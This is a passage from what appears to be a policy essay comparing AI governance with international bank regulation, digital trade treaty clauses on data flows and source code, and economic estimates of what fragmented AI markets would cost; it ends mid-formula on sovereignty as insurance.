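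The EU responded in the opposite way, by forming a banking union. The European Central Bank has supervised the union's largest banks since November 2014, and a joint board decides what happens when one of them fails, with a fund of about €80 billion that the banks pay for. When Spain's Banco Popular ran out of cash in June 2017, the board sold it overnight to Santander for one euro. Shareholders and junior bondholders took the losses and taxpayers paid nothing, an outcome governments had failed to achieve with Fortis.

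Later that month two banks in the Veneto region of Italy failed. The joint board decided they were not important enough for it to step in, so Italy dealt with them under national law, spending €4.8 billion in cash and providing guarantees of up to €12 billion. The union also lacks common deposit insurance, which the Commission proposed in 2015. Ten years later governments still had not agreed to it, partly because Germans feared paying for other countries' banks. In December 2023 Italy's parliament voted down a treaty change that would have let the eurozone's rescue fund lend to the banks' fund.

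The banking union is an unfinished, regional version of global federalism. Its members have pooled almost all supervision but only some of the money, so a saver's protection still depends on the national insurance scheme behind the bank. Voters have only indirect influence. The European Parliament approves the chief supervisor's appointment and can question whoever holds the post, but the answers do not decide elections.

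### The Financial Stability Board and peer review

Globally, governments settled for a weaker arrangement, a body with no legal power over its members. In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, created the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators. The board looks for weaknesses in the financial system, coordinates responses and publishes a yearly list of banks whose failure would endanger that system.

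The Basel Committee added peer review in 2012. Teams of officials compare each member's rules with the agreed standard and publish the result. BIS reports that many jurisdictions brought their rules closer to the standard during the reviews. But in 2014 the reviewers graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant," and the EU kept the main exceptions they had criticized. Publicity seems to correct oversights and small departures from the standard, but it has much less effect on deliberate ones.

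Credit Suisse, a bank on the yearly list, was a further test. Swiss regulators had spent years preparing for its failure with their American and British colleagues. When the bank failed in March 2023, Switzerland set the plan aside. It used emergency powers to arrange a sale to rival UBS for 3 billion francs and wiped out bonds worth about 16 billion. Contacts between the regulators probably helped prevent a wider panic, but the decision to depart from the plan was Switzerland's.

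Soft coordination of this kind combines integration with nation-states, two of the three corners of Rodrik's triangle. If governments follow the common standard, voters may get safer banks than any one country would have dared to require. The arrangement could become a golden straitjacket if governments copy each other's exceptions instead, because their rules then end up as loose as those of the least strict large market.

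### Equivalence

A state can also open its market to firms that follow foreign rules, provided it judges those rules good enough. The EU does this in many areas of finance and calls the decision equivalence. Equivalence is attractive because neither side has to rewrite its law, but the EU can grant or withdraw it unilaterally. In 2019 it withdrew equivalence for credit rating agencies from Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore because those countries had not kept up with changes in European law.

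The same year, the EU let equivalence for Swiss stock exchanges lapse. It wanted Switzerland to sign a broader agreement on how EU law would apply there, and used the exchanges as leverage even though nothing was wrong with Swiss exchange rules. Switzerland responded by barring EU exchanges from trading Swiss shares. Trading moved back to Zurich and the damage was small, though a country whose companies had less reason to trade at home could not have responded as effectively. The case also partly explains how Switzerland appears to combine all three of Rodrik's goals. Some of its market access depends on EU decisions in which Swiss voters have no part.

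For AI, equivalence would mean, for example, that Kenya accepted a safety approval from the American government instead of testing a model itself. That would save a small regulator a lot of work. But Kenya would rely on approvals it could not influence, and American developers would face the risk that Kenya might withdraw its recognition over an unrelated dispute.

### The accountability of the Basel Committee

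Critics object that Basel standards are effectively laws. Unelected officials negotiate them in private, large banks have the staff to influence the details, and by the time a parliament sees the text, changing it would mean departing from an international agreement. Until 2009, the Basel Committee had no members from developing countries, although many of those countries applied its rules. It now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, which still leaves out most states.

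The usual reply is that the committee's decisions aren't binding. It publishes drafts for public comment, as it did over almost six years for its second accord, and each country then decides through its own lawmaking how to adopt the result. Michael Barr and Geoffrey Miller, two American law professors, argued in 2006 that the comment periods and national lawmaking together gave the public more influence than critics acknowledged. Barr later joined the Federal Reserve's board, where he saw the national stage firsthand.

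In 2023, while he was the Fed's vice chair for supervision, American regulators proposed stricter capital rules. According to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026), the proposal went well beyond the international standard and failed because Congress, the banking industry and other Fed governors opposed it. So the reply is right that national institutions can refuse. But the case also suggests that refusal may benefit banks more than the public, since banks watch capital rules closely and most voters never hear of them.

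### Basel III in 2026

The third accord, Basel III, was the committee's response to the 2008 financial crisis. The first part, from 2010, required banks to hold more and better capital. The final part, completed in 2017, limits how far a bank can cut its capital requirement by using its own models. Under this limit, called the output floor, the requirement can't fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard formula gives.

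On March 19, 2026, American regulators proposed a new version. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) describes the expected fall in overall capital as modest and adds that banks would still hold much more than before the crisis. The R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), which approves of the package, reports that the Fed's board passed it by six votes to one. In a speech published a week earlier (Federal Reserve, 2026), Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as vice chair, had defended the departures from Basel as adjustments to American conditions.

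Barr cast the dissenting vote. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, Barr (2026) counted more than 20 significant ways in which the plan was weaker than Basel III. He calculated that, together with other recent changes, it would lower the largest banks' capital requirements by 6 percent, or $60 billion. The plan also drops the output floor for trading risk and caps the requirement at the result of the standard formula. Suppose a bank only trades, and the formula gives $10 billion. If the bank's own model gives $6 billion, the Basel floor would raise the requirement to $7.25 billion, while the American plan would leave it at $6 billion. If the model gives $12 billion, the American plan would cut the requirement to $10 billion. Barr feared that other countries would follow in a "race to the bottom."

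Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reported on December 1 that she expected the Fed to adopt the final rules by the end of the month.

The EU has applied all of Basel III except the trading rules since January 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*. It postponed the trading rules twice because the United States had not acted. In June 2026 it had no postponements left, so it softened the rules for three years from January 2027. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) fairly calls this a delay, because although the rules formally apply, any bank whose capital requirement would rise can use a multiplier that cancels the increase.

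A bank that wants to use its own model is supposed to pass a regular test of whether the model accounts for its actual profits and losses. In *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), the Commission made this test purely informative until the end of 2029, partly because other jurisdictions had done so. The European Parliament and the member governments gave the Commission the power to make such changes in a 2024 law. In effect, elected politicians agreed in advance to let a safety rule depend on what foreign governments did, which is a mild and voluntary form of the golden straitjacket.

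The EU's changes to the trading rules may also become permanent. *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026) reported in May that the Commission wanted lasting changes to keep level with the United States, and it was still working on them in December (Wilkes, 2026, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*). Canada and Japan had already adopted the rules. Evidently not everyone follows when a large market departs from the rules, but the EU did, and its banks compete with American ones for the same trades.

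### Proposals to copy finance for AI

The best-known proposal of this kind is in *The AI power paradox* (2023), by Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI developer Inflection. It calls for "technoprudentialism," meaning limiting AI's risks to global stability without choking off innovation, as financial institutions try to do for the economy. It proposes a scientific panel, arms-control measures between the United States and China, and a Geotechnology Stability Board modeled on the Financial Stability Board. The board would pool expertise, help governments respond to AI crises and deal directly with the largest developers. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous model, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so.

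The Financial Stability Board has never had a power like that, which is partly why governments accepted the board. Bremmer and Suleyman also want states to keep a final veto, which is hard to reconcile with a board that directs them. They say that AI governance must have no gaps, because one badly governed country could endanger everyone. Financial cooperation is a poor model by that standard, because it has had gaps for fifty years and its largest member is now widening one.

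In a more recent video for GZERO Media, Bremmer makes the more modest proposal that governments find ways to monitor AI, warn each other of threats and prevent harmful uses. The first two are close to what bank supervisors have achieved since 1975.

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues drew on a different part of finance when they proposed an international body that would certify countries rather than companies. Member states could refuse products that used AI from uncertified countries. The proposal was modeled partly on the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, making banks elsewhere wary of dealing with them. This is equivalence judged by a common body and enforced through market access. That enforcement would work poorly against a country whose developers give their models away, and the states with the largest markets could still ignore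 a bad rating, as the EU did in 2014.

The comparison with finance is strongest for hosted models, which a few large companies provide to customers in many countries. Many hospitals or banks may depend on the same company, so a single failure could affect them all at once. The home state can also harm foreigners just by acting within its own law. When American export controls cut off Fable 5 for all its users, foreign customers were in much the same position as the banks waiting for Herstatt's dollars. A modern Concordat could at least require the home state to warn host states before it shuts a model down.

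Like Icesave, hosted AI also tends to come from a company that answers mainly to another state and may have few assets in the host country. A host state could copy the American holding-company rule and require large developers to set up a local subsidiary with enough money to pay damages. People could then sue the subsidiary in the host state's courts, which could seize its assets. This would help with ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice, but it would give the host state hardly any say over how the parent company trains its models.

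Finding a number to regulate is harder. The 8 percent rule was crude, but everybody could calculate it, and capital absorbs a loss whether the cause is a bad mortgage or a dishonest trader. No measure of AI safety is as general. A model's size is easy to measure but does not stay informative for long. Bremmer and Suleyman note that within three years of GPT-3's release, open-source teams had matched it with models less than one-sixtieth as large. Developers can test their models for dangerous abilities, but if each designs its own tests, regulators will have the same problem bank regulators had with banks' own risk models. One possible remedy, modeled on the output floor, is a standard outside test that limits how much a developer's own results can count. Judging by the floor's fate in the United States, such a remedy might not last long once it becomes expensive.

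Finance also has a lender of last resort, a central bank that can create money and lend it to a sound bank when nobody else will. This often stops a panic within days. No comparable institution could undo a pandemic or recall a stolen cyberweapon. Even before a crisis, banks accept close supervision partly in return for access to central bank loans and deposit insurance. AI developers need licenses, electricity and chips from governments, but none of these gives regulators such constant leverage.

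The last difference is that models can be copied. When regulators close a bank, it stops taking deposits, and nobody can recreate it from a file. Meta's Llama-1 leaked onto the internet within days of its release in 2023, and no regulator could have recalled the copies. Bank supervisors rely on a bank staying where they can find it. Supervisors of an open-weight model would have to concentrate on the developer before release.

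## Treaty texts: what digital trade agreements allow governments to do about AI

Many governments have accepted binding rules on digital trade, mostly in regional agreements, whereas no state has to follow the standards that bank supervisors agree on. Azmeh and colleagues, who interviewed 41 officials, executives and experts in 2017 and 2018, trace these rules to a campaign by the United States and its technology companies. Trade agreements suited the campaign partly because governments can enforce them with trade penalties.

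The campaign's biggest success was the digital chapter of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which twelve countries signed in 2016. President Trump withdrew the United States the next year, and the other eleven kept the chapter in a successor agreement, the CPTPP. According to Public Citizen, an American consumer group that dislikes both agreements, the Trump administration copied the chapter into the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), and technology lobbyists got some of its exceptions removed.

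Three kinds of clause matter most for AI. A data-flow clause bars a government from blocking companies' transfers of information abroad, such as a question sent from Toronto to a model running in Virginia. A localization clause bars it from requiring companies to use servers on its territory. A source-code clause bars it from demanding a program's source code as a condition of sale. Governments negotiated the four agreements compared here before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and none of their digital chapters mentions AI.

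### Four agreements compared

| Clause | USMCA | CPTPP | EU–New Zealand | Mercosur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data flows | Art. 19.11: no restrictions | Art. 14.11: must allow transfers | Art. 12.4: bans only forced localization | Art. 7: must allow transfers |
| Public-policy exception for data flows | Yes, if the measure is necessary | Yes, if no stricter than required | General exceptions (25.1) and a privacy clause (12.5) | Yes, with no necessity test |
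| Localization | Art. 19.12: banned, no exception of its own | Art. 14.13: banned, with an exception | Art. 12.4: banned, general exceptions apply | Art. 8: banned, with an exception |
| Source code | Art. 19.16: covers code and algorithms | Art. 14.17: covers mass-market software | Art. 12.11: covers code | No clause |

The USMCA chapter (International Trade Administration, *Digital Trade*, 2023) is the strictest. A government may not "prohibit or restrict" transfers that a company makes for its business. WTO judges have interpreted "restriction" to include anything with a limiting effect (Rangel, Vipra and Wallach, *The Digital Trade Data Heist*, 2026), so even a tax on the sale of personal data might count. The ban on localization has no public-policy exception of its own, so a government that broke it would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions.

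The CPTPP is a little less strict. Article 14.11 begins by recognizing that each country may have its own requirements for data transfers (Centre for International Law, *Selected provisions*, 2023). The source-code clause covers only mass-market software, according to the *Chapter Summary* from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), and Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* adds that it excludes critical infrastructure. The clause probably wouldn't cover a model built for one customer.

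The EU took a narrower approach with New Zealand. Under the text in the World Trade Institute's *EU – New Zealand FTA* (2023), neither side may require local servers or data storage, ban storage or processing in the other's territory, or make data transfers depend on the use of local facilities. They remain free to regulate transfers in other ways.

Mercosur's *Acordo sobre Comércio Eletrônico do Mercosul* (2024) gives governments the most freedom to regulate. A measure that serves a legitimate public aim doesn't have to be necessary to achieve it, as long as the measure isn't arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. Other Mercosur rules prevail if they conflict with the agreement, and a member can leave on 90 days' notice. Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay signed the agreement in 2021, but according to Mercosur minutes from 2025, it was in force only for Uruguay and Paraguay.

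Rangel, Vipra and Wallach compared the USMCA, Mercosur and EU–New Zealand agreements for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries. They conclude that USMCA has the broadest obligations and the weakest exceptions, and the texts support this conclusion. Their evidence that the exceptions fail in practice is less convincing. USMCA's exception resembles the WTO's general exceptions, which governments have invoked unsuccessfully in 46 of 48 attempts. But a government whose defense fails does not always have to give up its policy, as the gambling case showed.

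Rangel and colleagues also worry about orders to delete a model. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models trained on improperly obtained data, and a foreign developer might call such an order a restriction on data flows. That argument seems weak, because the order would apply equally if the data had never left the country. Their concern about laws that restrict transfers directly is stronger.

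*The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2019), an article in *Trade, Law & Development*, takes the opposite view and argues that USMCA leaves governments scope to restrict data flows for legitimate aims. The disagreement is mostly about how a panel would apply the word "necessary." *Data Flows Obligations and Exceptions in the EU - New Zealand FTA* (2024), on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, suggests that the many differences in wording between agreements may not matter much, because the agreements use roughly the same language. This is plausible for data flows but not for source code.

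### The case for strong clauses

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American research institute, defends strict clauses. Its *Testimony to the US House Ways and Means Trade Subcommittee* counts 67 localization measures in 35 countries in 2017 and 144 in 62 countries in 2021. ITIF regards many of them as protectionism presented as privacy protection. France's security certificate for cloud services, for example, requires providers to store and process data inside the EU and limits foreign ownership. As a result, American firms, which provide much of the computing that AI needs, can hardly sell to French government agencies or to more than 600 companies that run essential services.

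ITIF mainly argues that data localization is unnecessary because a country's privacy law still applies to data sent abroad. If an American company with a European office sends Europeans' data to Virginia, European regulators can still fine the company. ITIF also accepts that some data flows should be illegal, such as child sexual abuse material.

The argument works for Google or Microsoft, which have offices and assets in Europe, but less well for Clearview, an American company that built facial recognition software from people's photos. Regulators in France, the Netherlands, Italy and Greece fined Clearview millions of euros and ordered it to delete data. It refused to comply, arguing that it had no office or customers in the EU. Localization would not have solved this either, because a company that ignores a fine can also ignore an order to use a local server.

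It is also unclear how much the clauses would reduce localization. ITIF ranked China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa as the most restrictive countries in 2021, and none of them belongs to USMCA or the CPTPP. The governments that accept a ban may mostly be those that had little interest in localization.

### A worked example: auditing a hiring model

Suppose Canada passes a law on AI models that rank job applicants. Before anyone can sell such a model, a private auditor has to inspect its code for signs of discrimination. An American developer refuses to hand over its code, and the United States complains under USMCA.

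The digital chapter does not apply to government procurement, so the complaint would fail if Canada required audits only for models that its own agencies buy. But this law also covers private employers.

Article 19.16(1) forbids governments from requiring access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of sale. The Canadian law imposes such a requirement, and the ban applies even though Canadian developers face the same requirement.

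Canada could argue that its auditors mainly need the model's trained parameters, or weights, because these determine most of the model's behavior. The chapter defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps," which fits poorly with billions of numbers produced by training. Canada might therefore be allowed to demand the weights but not the code, even though the weights are usually the more valuable secret. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* lists a side letter on source code and model weights as a possible change in the current review of the agreement.

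An exception in Article 19.16(2) allows regulators and courts to require a company to make code available to the regulator "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding," with safeguards against leaks. A private auditor is not a regulator, and a routine check of every model before sale is hard to describe as a specific inspection. The public-policy exception in Article 19.11 doesn't apply here because it covers only data flows.

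Canada would then have to rely on the general exceptions in Article 32.1, which come from GATS. They cover measures necessary to protect public morals or to enforce other laws that comply with the agreement. Canada could argue that racial discrimination in hiring offends public morals, or that it needs the audits to enforce its human rights law. The United States would reply that an auditor can test a model without seeing its code, by submitting thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name or sex. Canada would have to show that reading the code reveals discrimination that such tests miss. It might be able to show this for rare combinations of traits, but the United States would probably win.

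Suppose New Zealand passes the same law and a German developer refuses to comply. Article 12.11(2) of the EU–New Zealand agreement also bars governments from requiring access to source code as a condition of sale, so the law needs an exception.

Article 12.11(4)(a) preserves access to the code for regulators, courts, law enforcement and "conformity assessment bodies," which are organizations, often private, that check whether products meet legal requirements. They may see the code before or after sale to check compliance with the law, including laws on "non-discrimination and the prevention of bias." New Zealand would need to give its auditors this formal role, set a legal standard for them to check, and protect the code from leaks. Article 12.11(3)(b) also lets its authorities order changes to the code if the model fails the check.

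The privacy clause, Article 12.5, is little help because the law is about discrimination. Under Article 12.7, each side need only try to avoid requiring prior authorization for online services, and the article does not apply to a scheme that also covers hiring systems sold in other ways. If the source-code exception somehow failed, New Zealand could still turn to the general exceptions in Article 25.1, where it would face the same argument about necessity as Canada.

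So New Zealand could keep its audits, but Canada would probably have to redesign its own. Canada's regulator could, for example, inspect a particular model and receive the code itself, or Canada could require tests of the model's rankings that need no code. The two source-code clauses protect developers against much the same abuse, such as a government demanding code to pass to a local competitor. The EU–New Zealand wording leaves governments much freer to regulate with hardly any loss of integration, which supports Palley's argument that the rules of integration matter as well as its depth.

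### Buying, subsidizing and suing

USMCA still leaves governments some powerful tools. Article 19.4 requires equal treatment for foreign digital products, but it doesn't apply to subsidies, so Mexico could subsidize a national AI model. The chapter also doesn't cover procurement, so a government can require local servers for its own services. ICPA reports that Canada has publicly raised the idea of a "sovereign cloud" for government data on this basis. A government with enough money can therefore pursue much of the AI sovereignty it wants even under USMCA, the strictest of these agreements.

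A country's courts could most likely also hold a chatbot's developer liable for dangerous advice. Article 19.17 limits the liability of online services for information that other people provide, such as users' posts on a social network. It does not protect a service to the extent that the service itself created or developed the information, and a developer would find it hard to argue that somebody else wrote its chatbot's answers.

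### Adequacy: access without a treaty

For personal data, the EU relies more on its own decisions than on treaties. Under its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies may send personal data freely only to places where the European Commission finds that data is protected about as well as in the EU. Such a finding is called an adequacy decision, and it resembles equivalence in finance. As of 2025, 15 countries and territories had one, including Japan, Uruguay and New Zealand. The American decision covers only companies that join a privacy framework. Companies can send data elsewhere under standard contracts approved by the EU, but the European sender remains liable for breaches.

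Adequacy gives the EU both cross-border data flows and control over its own rules, but reduces foreign governments' control over theirs. A country that wants an adequacy decision has to bring its law close to European law, which its citizens have no vote on. If it refuses, its companies face more paperwork and risk than their competitors. Brazil, Britain and Kenya have adopted similar tests, an example of the Brussels effect.

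The arrangement is not very stable, because European judges can overturn it. The EU's Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for sending data to the United States, both times because of American surveillance. A Polish hospital that sends patients' records to an American model therefore depends on a court decision that neither Poland nor the United States controls. ITIF calls these rulings a double standard, since European governments conduct similar surveillance and nobody proposes to cut off data to China.

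Article 12.5 of the EU–New Zealand agreement is meant to protect this system from trade complaints. Each side may adopt the privacy measures "it deems appropriate," including rules on transfers. Rangel and colleagues read this as largely self-judging, meaning that a panel could not second-guess the government as long as the measure had a reasonable connection to privacy. That reading is less certain according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, because the clause lacks the usual wording of an exception. The EU has since kept to its general approach. It concluded talks with Australia in March 2026, and the blog's *The Australia-EU FTA Data Flows Obligations and Exceptions* (2026) quotes another clause on the right to regulate. A panel might use such a clause to interpret the rest of the agreement, although the clause is not itself an exception.

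### The American reversal

In 2019 the United States proposed USMCA's data-flow and localization clauses for a WTO agreement on electronic commerce, which more than 90 members were negotiating. In October 2023 it withdrew its support for those clauses. Katherine Tai, the US trade representative at the time, argued that setting strict international rules before the country had its own laws on privacy and data security would be "policy suicide." Within months, the United States began restricting data flows itself. A law passed in April 2024 forbids data brokers from transferring Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries, and a Justice Department rule on bulk data took effect a year later.

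Singapore, Japan and Australia, which led the talks, produced a text in 2024 without data-flow obligations. The United States still had reservations, partly because it considered the security exception too weak. Before the Yaoundé conference in March 2026, supporters asked in a WTO document to add the agreement to the organization's rules. Adding it requires the consent of every member, including those that took no part in the talks. Rangel and colleagues, who finished their paper in January 2026, describe the agreement's legal status as uncertain.

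WTO members have also promised since 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software. The promise has always been temporary, and in 2024 they extended it until the end of March 2026 at the latest. All four regional agreements contain a similar promise with no end date, so it would still apply to trade between their members if the WTO promise expired. These promises do not prevent ordinary taxes, so a country could charge sales tax on chatbot subscriptions if it taxed foreign and domestic developers alike.

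The United States has since looked for commitments that bind only its partners. In a 2025 agreement with the United States, Malaysia promises to ensure data transfers "across trusted borders, with appropriate protections." Cambodia makes a similar promise in its own agreement and agrees not to discriminate against American digital services. As Rangel and colleagues note, the United States accepts no matching obligation in either agreement.

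These clauses are shorter and vaguer than USMCA's. Malaysia could argue that a safety rule for foreign models is an "appropriate protection," but the United States could impose tariffs if it disagreed. Under USMCA, American and Mexican voters at least accept the same limits. These clauses require countries that mainly use American models to give up some of their freedom to regulate, without limiting the United States, where most of the AI developers are.

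### Have the clauses stopped any AI laws?

Researchers cannot answer this question from legal texts. In March 2024 the International Economic Law and Policy Blog still treated international rulings on digital trade rules as hypothetical. Burri (2021), in *Data Flows and Global Trade Law*, used a comprehensive dataset to trace how governments turned to regional agreements for data rules while the WTO was slow to adapt. That dataset covers data flows rather than AI, and even a full count of AI clauses would miss any plans that officials dropped because they feared a complaint.

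Companies use the clauses to argue against regulation. When the EU was drafting its Data Act, which limits some transfers of non-personal data, technology associations warned that unjustified restrictions could violate the EU's trade commitments. The EU adopted the law in 2023 anyway, but a government with a smaller market might have given in.

The American reversal is better evidence that governments take the clauses seriously. The United States gave up its own proposal to leave room for stronger regulation of technology, even though its companies stood to gain from the proposal. It would have had less reason to do so if it had expected the exceptions to protect its future laws.

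Governments can still change the clauses. In a statement from Melbourne, CPTPP ministers ordered negotiations on updated e-commerce rules from early 2026 (CPTPP, 2025), and a UK government policy paper lists AI among the subjects. An exception for outside auditors, like the one in New Zealand's trade agreement with the EU, would be a small addition.

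## Economic estimates of what separate AI markets would cost

Negotiators limited data localization in trade treaties partly because they considered it expensive. Economists have since tried to estimate the cost of localization and other barriers, and their results give a rough idea of what the limited integration of the Bretton Woods compromise would cost. The estimates range from a small gain to losses of about 5 percent of GDP, depending mostly on what governments block and how many countries take part.

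### Restricting data flows

A country that forbids data to leave shuts out models hosted abroad, unless the developer runs a copy in a local data center. The OECD and WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) estimates what such rules cost. (The OECD is a research and policy organization of mostly rich countries.)

The OECD and WTO used a computable general equilibrium model, a large set of equations for how firms and households in each country respond to prices. Researchers fit the model to real data, here for 2017, then change a cost and solve for the new levels of trade and output. The two organizations sorted countries into four groups by their data rules. The first group has no rules. The second has open safeguards, under which a company may send data abroad but stays responsible for protecting it. The third approves destinations or contracts in advance, as the EU does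 with adequacy decisions, and the fourth and strictest requires permission case by case.

In the model, new rules change the cost of trading and how much customers are willing to pay, which stands for trust. The table gives global changes in percent.

| Scenario | Trade costs | Willingness to pay | Exports | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country regulates data flows | −2.31 | −3.35 | −2.12 | −0.91 |
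| All countries let data flow with safeguards | −1.54 | +1.50 | +3.60 | +1.77 |
| Rival blocs restrict flows to each other | +1.40 | −0.79 | −1.76 | −0.94 |
| All countries restrict flows to all others | +6.90 | −3.46 | −8.45 | −4.53 |

Removing every rule lowers output because customers lose more than sellers save. Suppose a clinic would pay up to $100 for a foreign AI service that reads scans, as long as the law protects its patients' records. At the average figures, the seller saves $2.31 without that law, but the clinic will pay at most $96.65, so some clinics stop buying.

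This mechanism is plausible, but the estimate of its size is close to a guess. The OECD and WTO had no direct measure of trust, so they asked companies in 2022 how data rules affected them, and got 85 complete answers. On average, the companies thought open safeguards would raise their data management costs by 9.5 percent and their sales by 13.5 percent, though about a third said they did not know. The OECD and WTO used ratios between such figures to turn estimated trade costs into estimates of trust. If the true loss of trust were a third smaller than estimated, it would roughly cancel the savings, and most of the 0.91 percent loss would probably disappear.

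If nobody regulated data flows, rich countries would lose about 1.5 percent of GDP, while poorer ones would gain a little because they have few safeguards to lose. If everyone adopted safeguards and let data flow, low-income countries would gain about 5 percent of GDP and rich ones about 0.5 percent.

The best result in this model comes from an arrangement that stops short of the deepest integration. Countries keep their own privacy laws, but those without any adopt some, and those that require case-by-case permission drop that requirement. This is fairly close to the Bretton Woods compromise and costs nothing overall.

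The cost of data localization depends on what the law requires. If every country required companies to keep a local copy of their data, world GDP would barely change. If they also banned data transfers abroad in finance, telecommunications and computer services, world GDP would fall by 0.56 percent, and if the ban covered all sectors, it would fall by 4.63 percent. A government could therefore require AI companies to store records of their chatbots' answers locally at little cost, but a ban on sending users' questions abroad would be expensive.

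### Importing AI or making it at home

The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) estimates what countries stand to gain from AI. It extends the WTO's trade model with a sector for AI services, which grows to about 2 percent of world output by 2040. In the model, AI raises productivity by taking over some tasks from workers, and it lowers trade costs, for example through better translation. The report projects that by 2040 world GDP will be 12 to 13 percent higher, and trade 34 to 37 percent higher, than they would otherwise be.

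The four scenarios differ in how far poorer countries catch up. If they do not catch up, AI raises GDP by 7.6 percent in low-income countries and 13.7 percent in high-income ones. If countries with weak digital infrastructure close half the gap, the low-income gain rises to 11 percent. If they also become better at using AI, it reaches 15.3 percent. The last scenario instead improves countries' ability to produce AI services, which adds almost nothing to the gains from better infrastructure. The low-income gain stays at 11 percent, and the middle-income gain rises from 12.4 to 12.5 percent.

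The strongest economic argument against building a national AI industry is that AI services are easy to import and the sector that makes them is small compared with the sectors that use them. The OECD working paper *AI meets trade* similarly finds that countries slow to adopt AI can gain from cheaper imports, but need to use AI widely at home to stay competitive. Li, Melina and colleagues (2025) at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) are less hopeful that low-income countries can catch up. They find that AI could raise growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income ones, and that better access would only partly close the gap.

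No WTO scenario restricts trade in AI, so the results suggest only a rough upper limit on what separation would cost. A middle-income country that shut out all foreign AI and made none of its own could lose the whole gain from AI, more than 10 percent of GDP by 2040. The size of that gain is very uncertain. The WTO assumes that AI adds about 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth, the median estimate of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Daron Acemoglu's estimate of about 0.07 points would put the limit nearer 1 percent. The higher estimate looks more realistic, because both date from 2024, when models could do much less than they can now.

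### Splitting the trade in high-tech goods

In *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling*, IMF economists Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues (2021) simulated a split in hardware trade, in which the main technology powers stop trading electronics, machinery and transport equipment with each other. The powers that separate are China and the United States in one pair of scenarios, China and the OECD countries in a second, and China, the United States and Germany in a third. In one scenario of each pair, other countries keep trading with everyone, and in the other they have to join the power they trade with most.

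The losses come through three channels. First, exporters lose customers and cut investment. Second, each country has to make goods that others made more efficiently, which moves workers and capital into less productive uses. Third, countries stop learning from each other's research, which had added 0.4 to 0.5 percent a year to productivity in the leading economies. Cerdeiro and colleagues combined two models and a statistical analysis of patents to cover all three. The table shows the long-run percentage effect on output of the second channel alone when China and the United States separate.

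| Country | Others trade with both | Others must choose a side |
|---|---|---|
| China | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| United States | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Germany | 0.0 | −3.3 |
| South Korea | +0.1 | −2.0 |
| Japan | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Mexico | +0.4 | +0.8 |

Having to choose a side hurts most other countries much more than the dispute itself. With all three channels included, Cerdeiro and colleagues find that fragmentation can cost many economies about 5 percent of GDP. Part of this loss depends on an unrealistic rule for choosing sides, under which Japan joins China's bloc because it trades more with China, even though it is a close American ally. The simulation also leaves out trade in services, which includes hosted AI, and any attempt by governments to replace what they can no longer import.

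*AI in a Fragmenting World* (Eichengreen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) finds that fragmentation slows the spread of AI, but that "connector" economies with links to several technology powers can end up better off than if the world had never split. Financial fragmentation seems to hurt countries outside the blocs more than average. In the most extreme scenario in the World Economic Forum's *Trade and Financial Fragmentation Spreads Beyond Rivals as Costs Mount* (2026), they lose 10.7 percent of output, compared with 6.4 percent for the world. A country such as Indonesia might therefore gain from buying both American and Chinese AI while losing more from the same rivalry when it needs to borrow.

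### What the models omit

None of these models includes the value of democratic control. When rival blocs restrict data flows, the world average loss is 0.94 percent of GDP, or $376 per person a year in a country with an average income of $40,000. Voters might accept that loss in order to set their own rules, or they might think it far too high. GDP also doesn't show who receives the money. In the WTO's simulations, the return on capital rises by about 14 percentage points relative to wages, so a voter who lives on a salary has less reason to care about total GDP.

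The models also leave out most harm from AI itself. The OECD and WTO count a benefit from regulation only if customers notice it and will pay for it. A rule that keeps AI models from helping someone build a biological weapon doesn't make anyone pay more for accounting software, so it would appear here as a pure cost. Even a small reduction in risk could outweigh that cost. For example, if a disaster would destroy half a year's output, a rule that costs 0.1 percent of output every year would break even by lowering the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.2 percentage points. Separate markets would not necessarily achieve this, since the gravest harms can cross borders.

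Finally, the WTO's model omits the risk that a country could be cut off from foreign AI. In the model, foreign AI is always for sale, so a domestic supply has no value as a backup. Few governments would accept that assumption after the loss of Fable 5 in June 2026.

### Sovereignty as insurance

In *AI and sovereignty*, the economist Tera Allas (2026) treats AI sovereignty as a kind of insurance against this risk. She argues that governments should ask in which parts of the supply chain, and for which uses, sovereignty is worth its price, rather than whether they are sovereign. The answer depends largely on substitutes. A country that loses a supplier may be able to buy something similar, make the same product another way, go back to older technology, or rebuild the industry from scratch. In her examples, which range from synthetic vanilla to fighter jets, each option is worse than the one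 before. She cites a McKinsey finding that other supplier countries exist for three-quarters of the trade that now comes from only a few.

In symbols, her reasoning amounts to buying domestic capacity if

p × (L₀ − L₁) + R > K

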